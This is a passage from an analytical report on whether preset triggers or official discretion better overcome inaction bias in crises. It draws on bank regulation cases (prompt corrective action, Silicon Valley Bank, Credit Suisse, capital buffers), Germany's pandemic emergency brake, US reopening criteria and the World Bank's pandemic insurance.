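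A simple minimum, with complete freedom above it, is the best possible arrangement if and only if

F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

never falls as θ rises towards the point where the minimum takes over. Here F(θ) is the share of cases at or below θ, and f(θ) is their density, meaning how common cases are around θ. The condition fails only if cases become rarer very steeply. With β = 0.5, a 1% rise in θ may reduce the density by up to about 3%, and with β = 0.9 by up to about 11%. A simple minimum is therefore most likely to be enough when the bias is mild. If the condition fails, a more complicated arrangement does better, for example one that also removes some options in the middle.

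Amador and colleagues apply their result to governments that tend to overspend, where it implies a spending cap. In a crisis, the equivalent would be a minimum response that officials must carry out but may exceed. The analogy works well for buying masks, because a ministry can order any quantity, but less well for closing a border, which is closer to all or nothing.

Another compromise is an *escape clause*, which lets officials depart from a rule if they accept a penalty. In Lohmann's 1992 model, a government appoints a strict central banker and can overrule or dismiss her, but doing so would damage the government politically. Lohmann explains that in extreme circumstances the banker gives way just enough that the government has no reason to remove her. The government thus gets some flexibility without ever suffering the political damage.

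In the running example, suppose every alarm activates the response unless the official overrides it, and overriding loses her 4 units through embarrassment. The biased official counts acting as a loss of 6. If she knows that an alarm is false, she overrides it, because she would rather lose 4 than 6. If she can't tell, she acts, because overriding would lose her 4 plus a 25% chance of another 20, an expected loss of about 9. If she can spot half the false alarms, the public's loss falls from 0.40 to 0.145 per period, not counting her embarrassment.

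However, the same penalty stops the unbiased official from using her knowledge. An unnecessary response loses 1 unit and an override loses 4, so she acts on every alarm, even when she knows a response is unnecessary. The resulting loss is 0.194.

Ideally, officials would be punished only for unjustified overrides. Lohmann thinks this depends on who is watching. From 1973, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, announced an annual money supply target and regularly missed it. She argues that its reputation survived because it explained each miss to bankers, unions and economists who could follow the reasons. Voters can punish a government more severely than these groups can, but they find it harder to tell a good excuse from a bad one. Lohmann illustrates her theory with examples but doesn't test it, and people might have forgiven the Bundesbank because they were satisfied with its record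 on inflation. Still, the theory suggests that an official who overrides a health trigger should have to explain the decision to a panel of epidemiologists as well as to the press.

### The six parts of a usable trigger

Amador and colleagues point out that the conflict between commitment and flexibility disappears if an outsider can verify the circumstances, because a rule can then specify the right response to each one. Real indicators are never that good, but a usable trigger comes closer to such a rule by settling six things in advance. The example in the table is invented.

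| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What people measure | The share of hospital patients with pneumonia who test positive for a new virus |
| Threshold | The level that counts | 2% in two consecutive weeks |
| Certifier | Who confirms that the condition holds | The head of the national statistics office |
| Action | What happens next | The health ministry orders 50 million respirators |
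| Time limit | How soon it must happen | Within three days of certification |
| Exit | What ends the response | Less than 0.5% for six weeks, or six months without a renewal |

The 2016 US pandemic playbook set thresholds but did not require officials to act when they were reached. The 1976 swine flu programme specified an action but had no plan for ending it. Such a plan is useful from the start, because officials will more readily begin a response if they know how it will end.

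### From automatic triggers to advice

Triggers with all six parts can still differ in how much freedom they leave officials. An automatic trigger leaves the least, and it works best when the indicator is reliable, officials are strongly biased toward inaction, and a false alarm does little harm.

A weaker kind of rule makes the response the default but includes an escape clause, which lets officials override it if they publish their reasons. The response goes ahead if they do nothing, so they can no longer prevent it by delaying. This is probably the best choice when officials are both biased and well informed.

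A duty to decide by a deadline is weaker still. The official may refuse, but she has to do so by a set date and under her own name. This wouldn't necessarily help with the official who needs 30% confidence, since she could meet every deadline by refusing. The duty helps if being named makes her also fear blame for a missed crisis. The 1976 swine flu memo, with its two-week deadline, had roughly that effect on the White House.

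The weakest kind is advice, such as WHO's temporary recommendations, which governments are free to ignore. Advice can help an official who underestimates how common crises are, but it helps much less if the official already knows the risk and is afraid to act.

One plan can use several of these strengths. For example, a government could order masks automatically and require a minister to decide about schools within 48 hours.

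### How triggers fail

Some indicators move too late. The 1,000-bed hospital in the earlier example was certain to fill once it had 125 patients, so a threshold based on patient numbers can't be higher than that. If the response takes another three days to organise, the threshold has to be about 62. The hospital would overflow with a threshold of 800, even though that number might look cautious.

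People can also manipulate an indicator once a decision depends on it. A mayor whose city must close at 50 reported cases per 100,000 residents can keep the number down by testing fewer people. Kydland and Prescott warn more generally that a change of policy changes how people behave, so an accurate indicator may become misleading once it is used as a trigger. An independent certifier who tests a random sample of residents would make manipulation harder.

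The people who negotiate a trigger may set the threshold too high because they will be bound by it. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) argues that the damage from breaking a strong commitment is a key reason policymakers avoid making one. A high threshold lets them appear committed while making it unlikely that they will have to act. In the running example, a rule that required a 30% chance of a crisis would lead to a loss of 0.40 per period, the same as under the biased official. Fixing a response in advance therefore helps only if the people who write the rule are less biased than the official would be. They may well be, because the drawbacks of acting seem more distant to them, but this is not guaranteed.

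A publicly known trigger can also make people flee before it takes effect. Residents who expect the authorities to seal off their city at 100 cases may leave at 90 and take the virus with them. Investors have a similar reason to sell shares in a weakening bank before regulators step in. A secret threshold would prevent this, but then the public could not hold officials to it. Automatic triggers are easier to attach to actions that nobody wants to escape, such as buying supplies.

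Finally, politicians can repeal a trigger just when it is about to bind them. Lohmann observes that a government can abolish an institution as easily as it created it unless something stands in the way. The UK Parliament passed the Coronavirus Bill in three sitting days and could have repealed an inconvenient trigger just as fast. The strongest protection is to require the consent of a second body with its own reasons to refuse. In Germany, changes to the law guaranteeing the Bundesbank's independence needed the agreement of the upper house of parliament, which the regional governments controlled. Those governments wanted to keep their right to appoint most of the bank's council, so the federal government could change the system in 1957 and 1992 only after long delays and with considerable political damage to itself.

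## Automatic triggers and discretion in financial crises

Banks fail more often than severe pandemics strike, so bank regulation provides more evidence of how well triggers work. Over the past few decades, regulators have tried almost every degree of automatic response, from laws that force them to close a weak bank to plans they may use or ignore.

| Device | Indicator | What can follow | How much discretion remains |
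|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt corrective action | A bank's capital ratios | Restrictions, then closure | Little, once the bank crosses a threshold |
| Money market fund gates | The share of a fund's assets that it can quickly turn into cash | A fee on withdrawals or a temporary ban on them | The fund's board chooses |
| Countercyclical capital buffer | How fast credit is growing relative to the economy | Banks must hold more capital | The national authority chooses, guided by a formula |
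| Resolution plan | Whether a bank can survive | The authorities impose losses on its owners and creditors | The authorities choose case by case |

Most of these devices involve a bank's *capital*, which is roughly what the bank owns minus what it owes. Capital absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the deposit insurance fund.

### Prompt corrective action

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, critics blamed US regulators for acting too slowly against failing lenders. Congress responded in 1991 with *prompt corrective action*, which requires regulators to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) sets out the thresholds that applied during the financial crisis of 2008–2010:

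| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Harsher measures, such as dismissing managers |
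| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | – | – | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

The first two ratios compare a bank's capital with its assets weighted by risk, while the leverage ratio uses unweighted assets. Tier 1 is the higher-quality part of a bank's capital, mostly shareholders' equity. A bank must pass all three tests, so one with 9% total capital and 6% Tier 1 capital is still undercapitalised if its leverage ratio is 3.5%. In 2013 regulators raised some of the thresholds, including the Tier 1 requirement for a well-capitalised bank, which went from 6% to 8%.

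On paper this is a very good trigger. It has an indicator, thresholds, a regulator to certify the result, prescribed actions, a deadline, and an exit for banks that rebuild their capital. But it did not achieve its main goal of preventing losses to the deposit insurance fund. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the bottom three categories. By the end of that period:

- 270 had failed;
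- 223 were still undercapitalised or on the official list of problem banks;
- 46 had dissolved with little or no loss to the fund;
- 30 were open and out of trouble.

All 270 failures caused losses to the fund, and the median was 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without ever becoming undercapitalised, and their median loss was 29.1%. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that prompt corrective action had reduced losses by one to three percentage points of assets, but this reduction was not statistically significant.

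The main problem was that capital falls late. When borrowers stop repaying, a bank's capital shrinks only after it records the loss. In the third quarter of 2007, non-performing loans and repossessed property made up 2.2% of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 0.8% at similar healthy banks. Most of the failures came two or three years later. Nearly half of the 270 banks that became undercapitalised failed within two quarters of doing so. GAO had already called capital a lagging indicator in February 2007.

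GAO also tested whether other indicators would have given an earlier warning. It built a statistical model from earnings, bad loans, easily sold securities, unstable funding and the concentration of lending, as well as capital. In early 2008, the model estimated an average failure risk over the next year of about 20% for the banks that would fail without triggering the rule, compared with 3% for healthy banks. With the running example's 5% threshold, a regulator would have intervened at the average bank in the first group but not in the second. But GAO built the model after many of the failures had happened, and the averages don't show how many healthy banks would have set off false alarms.

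The loss figures also leave out some benefits of the rule. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks, told GAO that many banks hold extra capital to stay above the thresholds, so those banks may never appear in the failure statistics. Regulators also said that the rule helped state officials close banks despite strong pressure to give the banks more time, and that the 90-day period allowed buyers to inspect a failing bank and bid more for it. The automatic trigger therefore helped regulators overcome inaction bias in closing banks, but only after much of the money had been lost.

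### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 without triggering prompt corrective action. Its parent company had a core capital ratio of 12% at the end of 2022, above the average for banks of its size. On 12 March, New York regulators closed Signature Bank, whose ratio had been 10%. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reported an estimated loss to the insurance fund of $22.5 billion from the two failures.

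Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio looked healthy partly because of how the rules measured it. The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. At the end of 2022 it had about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its parent's total equity of about $16 billion. Those losses did not reduce the bank's regulatory capital unless it sold the bonds.

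The run was also far too fast for a 90-day process. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave the next day. Together, these amounts equal about four-fifths of the deposits the bank reported at the end of 2022.

Supervisors had wide discretion to intervene before the capital trigger applied, and they had noticed many of the problems. Federal Reserve records show 31 open supervisory findings against the company at the end of 2022, about three times the number that officials told GAO was normal for this kind of bank. The most important problems were in how the bank managed interest rate risk. According to *Key Takeaways*, from the Federal Reserve's own review of the failure, examiners identified these weaknesses in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. They planned to downgrade the bank's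 rating for this risk, but it failed before they had finished. They had also started work on an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not completed it eight months later.

The review called this approach "too deliberative" and criticised supervisors for continuing to gather evidence in a culture that depended on consensus. The good rating the bank had received when it was smaller also made later downgrades harder. This resembles the shifting baseline in gradual crises, because supervisors judged each new problem against an established view that the bank was well run. The Federal Reserve review quoted an earlier report on supervision that had criticised "delay from a consensus-driven culture", so the central bank had known about the problem for years.

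Michael Barr, who led the review, blamed policy as well as culture. From 2019, the Federal Reserve had put more emphasis on reducing the burden on banks and had required supervisors to meet a higher standard of proof. Barr favoured stricter regulation, so his account of these changes deserves some caution. But he also admitted in his covering letter that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action" (Federal Reserve, 2023), and the unfinished enforcement action is documented.

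Supervisors also had an unclear activation rule. They were supposed to consider ten factors before escalating a concern, such as the number and seriousness of open findings. But the guidance did not specify how many findings were too many, and the tenth factor was "any other circumstances" that justified action. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that more specific criteria could leave examiners too little room to respond to new risks. This is a reasonable defence of discretion in general, but examiners did not use the discretion they had in this case.

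The FDIC was just as slow with Signature Bank. In 2018 it made recommendations about the bank's access to cash that were still unresolved when the bank failed five years later. It took enforcement action only the day before the failure. In August 2023 the FDIC told examiners to consider escalating any serious concern that a bank had left uncorrected for a full examination cycle, and to justify in writing any decision not to escalate. GAO calculated that this policy would have required examiners to consider action against Signature as early as 2019, though they could still have declined.

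### Whether regulators really wait too long

Delay before a failure does not prove inaction bias, because supervisors may also wait at banks that later recover. In GAO's study of the 2008–2010 failures, 82.5% of the 252 failed banks had been on a watch list within the two years before they failed, and the median gap between listing and failure was 631 days. But 702 banks were on the official list of problem banks at the end of 2009 and 157 banks failed in 2010, so more than three-quarters of the listed banks survived the year. Closing them all would have been a serious mistake. The better evidence of bias is that regulators often took no enforcement action, or took it only in the last days, when milder steps such as limits on risky lending were available much earlier.

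Two academic studies avoid some of this hindsight. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), used the fact that state and federal supervisors take turns examining many US banks on a fixed schedule, so the same bank faces both, whatever its condition. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. Bank failures were more common where state supervisors were more lenient, which suggests that their leniency did not come from better information. State supervisors seemed to be lenient because they were concerned for the local economy and, to some extent, because they lacked resources. The study found no support for the popular theory that lenient examiners were hoping for jobs in the industry.

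Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç's *The Politics of Bank Failures* (2005) examines political motives in how governments treated large private banks in 21 emerging markets in the 1990s. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its licence before an election than after one. An approaching election does not improve a bank's finances, so this is strong evidence that officials delay for reasons unrelated to the bank. It is less certain that the same applies to independent regulators in rich countries.

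US regulators have also made little use of powers that leave the decision to them. Section 39 of the same law, a companion to prompt corrective action, covers problems other than capital, such as poor management. Congress made it more flexible in 1994. FDIC officials told GAO they had used it to escalate a concern only three times since January 2018, and Federal Reserve officials said they had not used it this way, partly because it excludes holding companies. In 2010 Congress told the Federal Reserve to write a rule for early intervention at large banking groups, based on indicators other than capital. The Federal Reserve proposed one in 2012 but had not finalised it when GAO reported in March 2024.

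GAO has recommended triggers based on measures other than capital since 2011. The regulators set up a working group, which had considered the options by June 2015 but had not added any such trigger, according to GAO. After the 2023 failures, GAO asked Congress to consider requiring these triggers. FDIC officials agreed that they would cost little and would help banks avoid the mistakes of 2023, but worried that the next crisis would have different causes. That concern supports choosing broad indicators and keeping discretion alongside them. It is a weak reason to rely on capital alone, since capital measures have already failed to flag two very different crises.

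More recent reforms have focused on how examiners work. In October 2025 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed defining an "unsafe or unsound practice" more narrowly, so that examiners would generally have to show that it was likely to do material harm to a bank's finances. This could stop examiners from burying urgent problems under dozens of procedural complaints, as may have happened at Silicon Valley Bank, but it could also give hesitant examiners another reason to wait for proof. In June 2026 American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reported that GAO was pressing the FDIC to move examiners between posts so that they stay impartial. Rotation may help when examiners have grown too close to a bank, but the rules would still let them keep collecting evidence instead of acting.

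Investors could not easily have made up for the supervisors' delay. GAO found in September 2026 that the banks that failed in 2023 had breached their own risk limits and did not report the breaches in their earlier annual disclosures.

### Gates that investors could see coming

Money market funds hold short-term debt, and many companies use them like bank accounts. The funds are exposed to runs because investors can withdraw at any time, while a fund may need weeks to sell its assets at a fair price. After a run in 2008, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) introduced a rule that took effect in 2016. If a fund's *weekly liquid assets*, meaning those it could turn into cash within a week, fell below 30% of the total, its board could charge investors up to 2% to withdraw or stop withdrawals for up to ten business days (a *gate*). The rule applied to *prime funds*, which lend to companies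 and banks, but not to funds that hold only government debt.

But funds published this percentage every day, so investors could watch it approach 30%. Suppose a fund has $100 million, of which $40 million is liquid. If it uses liquid assets to pay out $15 million in withdrawals, it has $25 million of liquid assets out of $85 million, or 29%. An investor who expects others to withdraw that much therefore has a strong reason to leave first, even if she thinks the fund's assets are sound.

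In March 2020 investors withdrew about 30% of the money in prime funds open to outside institutions within two weeks. In *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (2021), Lei Li, Yi Li, Marco Macchiavelli and Xing Zhou found that daily outflows accelerated more at funds with fewer liquid assets, which were closer to the 30% liquidity threshold below which funds could suspend withdrawals or charge fees for them. They concluded that the possibility of these restrictions had made the run worse. The run stopped only after the Federal Reserve began lending to banks so that they could buy the funds' assets.

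Investors might have fled the less liquid funds anyway, so the estimates do not perfectly isolate the effect of the gates. But fund managers' behaviour supports the same conclusion. Some sold longer-term assets into a falling market to keep their liquid share above 30%, which defeated the purpose of holding liquid assets for an emergency. The trigger did this damage even though no fund imposed a gate or a fee.

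In July 2023 the SEC abolished the gates and removed the link between fees and the 30% line. It raised the minimum share of weekly liquid assets from 30% to 50%. It also required institutional prime funds to charge departing investors for the cost of their withdrawals when net withdrawals exceed 5% of assets in a day, unless that cost is negligible. The new fee is more automatic than the old rule but gives investors less reason to run, because paying for one's own withdrawal is much less frightening than losing access to one's money. No run as severe as that of March 2020 has yet tested it.

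### The countercyclical capital buffer

The *countercyclical capital buffer* is extra capital that banks build up in good times and may use in bad ones. International regulators created it after the 2008 crisis as part of the Basel III standards. Authorities set it as a percentage of banks' risk-weighted assets. In a downturn, they can cut the rate so that banks can absorb losses without having to reduce lending.

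The main indicator for raising the buffer is the *credit-to-GDP gap*. To calculate it, an authority divides the total debt of households and companies by the country's annual output, and subtracts the long-run trend of that ratio. Under the international guide, the buffer is zero if the gap is 2 percentage points or less, and 2.5% if it is 10 points or more. In between,

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8.

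If credit is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 points and the suggested buffer is 1.25%. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another €1.25 billion of capital. The authority must consider this result but may choose a different rate, an approach regulators call *guided discretion*.

The formula can react far too late after a crash. If credit falls to 130% of GDP while the trend is still 145%, the gap is minus 15 points, and credit could then grow faster than the economy for years before the formula indicated any buffer. Authorities therefore have good reason to consider other evidence, but doing so also makes it easy to find a reason to wait. Bernhard Herz and Jochen Keller found, in *How Do Regulators Set the Countercyclical Capital Buffer?*, that the recommended indicator barely explains authorities' decisions, so in practice they rely much more on discretion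 than on guidance.

The United States has never raised its countercyclical capital buffer above zero. Federal Reserve policy is to raise it when risks to the financial system are meaningfully above normal, but officials can disagree about when that is. In March 2019, after almost ten years of economic growth, Governor Lael Brainard cast the only vote against keeping the buffer at zero. The majority's position was defensible because other US capital requirements were already high. Still, it is hard to identify a better time to build a buffer than during a long expansion.

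Whether a country uses the countercyclical capital buffer seems to depend partly on who makes the decision. *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (Edge and Liang, 2020) compared 58 countries, 14 of which had used the buffer by May 2019. Forty-seven had a financial stability committee that brought together the central bank, bank regulators and often the finance ministry. Only 13 of these committees were relatively strong, judged by whether they had a legal foundation, a chair, a voting process and some power to act or to make other agencies explain inaction. Countries with the strongest committees were three times as likely to use the buffer as those with the weakest, after controlling for credit growth and the severity of the last crisis. An earlier version, *Financial stability committees and the countercyclical capital buffer* (Edge and Liang, 2020),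 found that they were twice as likely to use it as countries with weaker committees, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Committees with four or more agencies were less likely to act than a single authority, as the volunteer's dilemma would suggest. Countries were also about three times as likely to use the buffer when a committee or finance ministry had direct authority over it as when the existing bank regulator did. This is surprising, because one might expect elected ministers to be more afraid of annoying borrowers. Edge and Liang suggest this is because bank regulators are used to judging individual banks, whereas a new body has to set up a regular process for judging the whole system.

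The study also found that strong committees made no difference to the extra capital that countries require of their most important banks. International standards largely prescribe that surcharge, and countries set it only once, so good governance apparently matters most where officials have to keep making a discretionary choice. The results are correlations, though, and more frequent use of the buffer is not necessarily an improvement. The study adjusted for past losses, but a determination to prevent another crisis might still explain why countries both created strong committees and raised their buffers.

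### Replacing the trigger with a standing buffer

When the pandemic arrived in 2020, most EU countries had little or no countercyclical buffer to release. *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025), a joint report by the European Central Bank and the European Systemic Risk Board, puts the average at 0.3% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2019. Regulators in the euro area freed up €140 billion of capital for banks at the start of the pandemic, but only €12 billion, or 9%, came from this buffer. Most of the rest came from relaxing other requirements. The credit indicators could not have predicted a virus, so even an authority that followed the formula exactly might have had nothing to release.

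Many authorities have since adopted a *positive neutral rate*, under which banks hold some of the buffer even when risks are normal. The UK was the first. By January 2025, 17 countries in the European Economic Area had followed, mostly with target rates between 0.5% and 2%. If a 1% rate had applied throughout the EU in 2019, the buffer would have been about three times as large.

An authority can phase in the buffer slowly while banks are profitable, so it has much less need to recognise a boom in time and does not have to announce that a dangerous bubble has begun. Most authorities in the survey do not expect this approach to make the buffer any higher at the peak of the cycle. However, banks carry the extra capital in ordinary years, which may make loans slightly more expensive. Some authorities also think that another tool, the systemic risk buffer, suits unexpected shocks better, and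 Italy has used it instead.

Releasing the buffer still requires a decision, but probably an easier one than rebuilding it. In 2020 most countries that had a buffer released it, since few people object to relief for banks and borrowers in a crisis. Rebuilding it afterwards is unpopular, so inaction bias could easily return at that stage. Countries that explain in advance when they will rebuild the buffer make it harder for themselves to delay. Banks may also refuse to use the released capital if they expect to have to replace it soon.

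EU law still gives the credit-to-GDP gap a prominent role, which most of the authorities surveyed wanted to reduce. In December 2025 the European Central Bank went further and recommended merging the European capital buffers into two, only one of which authorities could release.

### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse is the clearest recent case of a prepared financial plan that went unused. After 2008, regulators required the world's largest banks to prepare for *resolution*, an orderly way of rescuing or winding up a bank without taxpayers' money. Under the plan for Credit Suisse, the Swiss regulator FINMA would have wiped out the shareholders and turned tens of billions of francs of the bank's bonds into new shares, giving the bank fresh capital over a weekend.

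Credit Suisse had suffered years of scandals and losses. FINMA reported carrying out 108 on-site inspections of the bank between 2018 and 2022, which produced 382 points requiring action, 113 of them of high or critical importance. As in California, supervisors documented the problems thoroughly but did not get the bank to fix them. Customers withdrew about CHF 138 billion of deposits in the last quarter of 2022, yet the bank's core capital ratio was 14.1% at the end of the year. The run resumed after Silicon Valley Bank failed.

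On Sunday 19 March 2023 the Swiss authorities announced that UBS would buy its rival Credit Suisse for CHF 3 billion. The government used emergency powers to allow the merger without a shareholder vote. It guaranteed up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's losses, and the Swiss National Bank offered very large emergency loans, some of them backed by the state.

The authorities gave several reasons for preferring the merger. No bank of this size and international reach had been put through resolution before, and the authorities feared that doing so in nervous markets would set off a wider crisis. Imposing losses on bondholders abroad carried legal risks. A sale to a stronger bank could also restore customers' confidence by Monday morning, whereas converting bonds would mainly have added capital to a bank that already appeared to have enough.

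The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, reviewed the case in October 2023. It concluded that resolution had been an executable alternative and that the international framework was basically sound. It also found obstacles, especially the treatment of converted bonds under US securities law and the need for a reliable public source of cash during a resolution. If the plan was executable, the authorities' fears were about its consequences, which planning alone could not have settled until a resolution of this kind had been tried.

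The merger worked as crisis management. Panic did not spread, and UBS gave up the state guarantee in August 2023 without having drawn on it. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2024 that the authorities had averted a global financial crisis, but it criticised FINMA for granting Credit Suisse generous relief from capital rules years earlier.

The rescue of Credit Suisse makes the next crisis harder to handle. Most of the bank's bondholders lost nothing, so investors have less reason to believe that they will bear losses in future. The same problem arises with houses on flood plains. Switzerland's one remaining global bank, UBS, also has a balance sheet about twice the country's annual output, and no domestic rival is large enough to buy it. In June 2025 the government proposed that UBS hold much more capital against its foreign subsidiaries, which would reduce the chance that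 it needs a rescue.

Holders of Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds, which were designed to absorb losses in a crisis, lost everything when FINMA wrote off about CHF 16 billion of them. The bonds had an automatic trigger based on the bank's capital ratio, but that ratio was well above the threshold. FINMA relied instead on a vaguer clause about the bank's viability and on the emergency legislation. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the write-off was unlawful, partly because Credit Suisse had met its capital requirements at the time, and FINMA appealed. Discretion let the regulator act when the automatic trigger had not been met, but the regulator then had to defend its decision in court for years.

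### Which designs overcame inaction bias

Prompt corrective action is the only one of these devices that clearly made reluctant regulators do something unpopular. It relied on a number that is hard to dispute, but the drawback was that the number moved late. An earlier indicator, such as a sharp rise in bad loans, would produce more false alarms, so it should trigger something milder than closure, such as a ban on rapid growth or on dividends, which could be reversed with little harm if the bank proved healthy.

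The positive neutral buffer is the most promising alternative, because it moves the difficult decision to a time when it is easiest to make. The same approach suits other preparations that are useful in many kinds of crisis and cheap enough to maintain all the time. It would not have helped with Credit Suisse, because capital was not the immediate problem and authorities cannot keep a bank permanently in resolution as a precaution.

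For decisions that can't be made before a crisis, the FDIC's 2023 instruction is probably the best model among these cases, because it preserves examiners' discretion but makes it harder for them to wait. The FDIC told GAO that it intended to go further and expect escalation whenever a concern stays open too long. How well this works will depend on whether managers ever reject an examiner's written justification for waiting.

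## Predefined triggers in epidemics, famine, floods and drought

Outside banking, governments and aid agencies have set triggers in advance for epidemics, floods and drought. The indicators are often less clear-cut than a bank's accounts, and local politicians can sometimes decline to act on them.

### Germany's emergency brake

On 3 March 2021 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and the heads of the 16 states agreed to relax the winter lockdown in stages. They also agreed on an "emergency brake", under which any district or state was to bring back the stricter rules if its seven-day total stayed above 100 new infections per 100,000 people for three days running.

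The agreement had no legal force until each state wrote it into its own regulations, and several states weakened it in the process. Brandenburg at first set its threshold at 200. North Rhine-Westphalia let districts above 100 keep shops open to customers with a negative test. The national rate passed 100 around 21 March, and a week later Merkel complained on television that some states were not doing what they had promised. The state leaders had accepted the threshold when the rate was about 65 and the agreement mainly offered them a way to reopen. Less than three weeks later, it required many of them to close shops again, which was much harder to explain to voters.

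The federal parliament then turned the brake into a law, which took effect on 23 April. IamExpat's *Top German court deems emergency brake lawful, paving way for new curbs* confirms that the law kept the condition of three consecutive days above 100. Contact limits and a 10 p.m. curfew applied two days after a district met this condition, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *‘Situation of Extreme Danger’*. Above 165, schools had to stop teaching in person. The restrictions ended once a district had stayed below the threshold for five working days. The law had all six parts of a usable trigger, and no state could opt out. But by the time it took effect, the national rate had been above 100 for about a month.

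Infections soon fell, from nearly 170 per 100,000 in late April to about 5 at the end of June, but it is doubtful how much the law contributed. Statisticians at the University of Munich reported in May 2021 that the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, showed no direct connection with the brake or with earlier lockdown measures. But a national average can hide the effect of rules that start on different days in different districts, so this does not prove the restrictions were useless. The fall in cases is also poor evidence for the law, because vaccination was speeding up and the weather was getting warmer.

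Opponents challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court. The civil liberties organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte brought a complaint on behalf of twelve people, including members of the federal and Berlin parliaments. On 5 May the court refused to suspend the curfew, but said in a press release, *Applications for a preliminary injunction against night curfews* (2021), that this did not settle whether the curfew was constitutional. In November the court rejected the complaints and held in its order, *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021), that such measures must meet the general constitutional standards in every respect. According to Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the judges emphasised parliament's latitude at almost every point. A legislature can therefore tie even severe restrictions to a numerical threshold, at least in Germany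 and for a limited period.

By the time of the ruling, the brake no longer existed. Parliament had let it expire at the end of June, when cases were low, and had later told the states to watch hospital admissions and choose their own thresholds. According to Lex-Atlas, a project by legal scholars, some regions passed 1,000 weekly infections per 100,000 that autumn, while politicians shied away from another national lockdown during the change of government. Vaccination had made the average infection less dangerous, so a threshold of 100 would probably have been too strict, but parliament could have raised it and kept the automatic response.

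### The US criteria for reopening

On 16 April 2020, the White House published criteria for lifting restrictions in *Opening Up America Again*. A state was first supposed to see a 14-day fall in reports of influenza-like and COVID-like illness, and a fall in either confirmed cases or the share of tests that were positive. Its hospitals also had to be able to treat every patient without crisis care and to test staff at risk. A White House fact sheet called these criteria "clear benchmarks", but also said that governors could tailor the reopening to their state.

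The benchmarks were not very clear. According to *Our Criteria & Sources*, from COVID Exit Strategy, a website that tracked the states' progress, the guidelines did not identify data sources or measures, so the site's staff had to interpret them. The criterion for cases also let governors choose between the number of cases and the share of tests that were positive. If a state found 200 infections in 1,000 tests and, two weeks later, 300 in 2,000 tests, its cases would have risen by half, but it could still pass because the positive share would have fallen from 20% to 15%. One reason to allow this is that wider testing finds infections that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but it makes the criterion easier to meet.

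Three weeks after the guidelines appeared, *AP analysis* (Smith, Forster and Cassidy, 2020) found that 17 states did not appear to have had a 14-day fall in either cases or positive test rates. According to the fuller text in Florida Politics, seven of these states stayed closed, while the other ten, including Alabama, Ohio and Tennessee, had begun to reopen or were about to. Of the 33 states that met this criterion, 25 were also reopening.

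At least ten states reopened too early by the government's own criteria, on any reasonable count. The University of Maryland's *New Data Shows States Not Meeting Reopening Benchmarks* (2020) assessed all of the criteria and found that no state met every one. If states had to meet them all, then all 35 that were reopening did so too early. When an activation rule is unclear, it can be hard to tell whether anyone has broken it.

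Donald Trump gave governors little reason to comply with the guidelines. The day after publishing them, he tweeted "LIBERATE MINNESOTA!" and similar messages about Michigan and Virginia, which BuzzFeed News described as a departure from his own plan. When reporters asked him in May about states that had missed the benchmarks, he said of the governors, "We rely on them. We trust them," according to West Hawaii Today (2020). The guidelines were not binding, and governors who ignored them faced no penalty.

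Complying more strictly with the case benchmark would not have solved the problem. Arizona, Florida and Texas had some of the country's worst outbreaks that summer, though none was among the 17 states that failed the AP's test. But the AP checked only one of the criteria, and the guidelines also asked states to meet the criteria again before each further stage of reopening. A governor who followed that rule would probably have noticed the new outbreak sooner.

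### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility had a much stronger trigger, because it was written into an insurance contract. The Bank launched the facility in 2016, after donors were slow to fund the Ebola response in West Africa. Its *cash window* paid out when a steering body of donors approved a request. Its *insurance window* could pay up to $425 million if an outbreak met conditions fixed in advance. Donors paid the premiums. The Bank raised the cover from insurers and from buyers of pandemic bonds, who would lose money if the trigger was met.

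The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus outbreak:

- at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries that borrow from the Bank;
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries;
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases;
- exponential growth in cases in the borrowing countries;
- at least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak.

The last condition was the most controversial. If infections double every six days, they grow about 16,000-fold in 12 weeks of uncontrolled spread. A waiting period presumably reassures investors that they will not have to pay for an outbreak that soon fades, but money meant for a fast response loses much of its value during the wait.

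| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | First public report of the outbreak |
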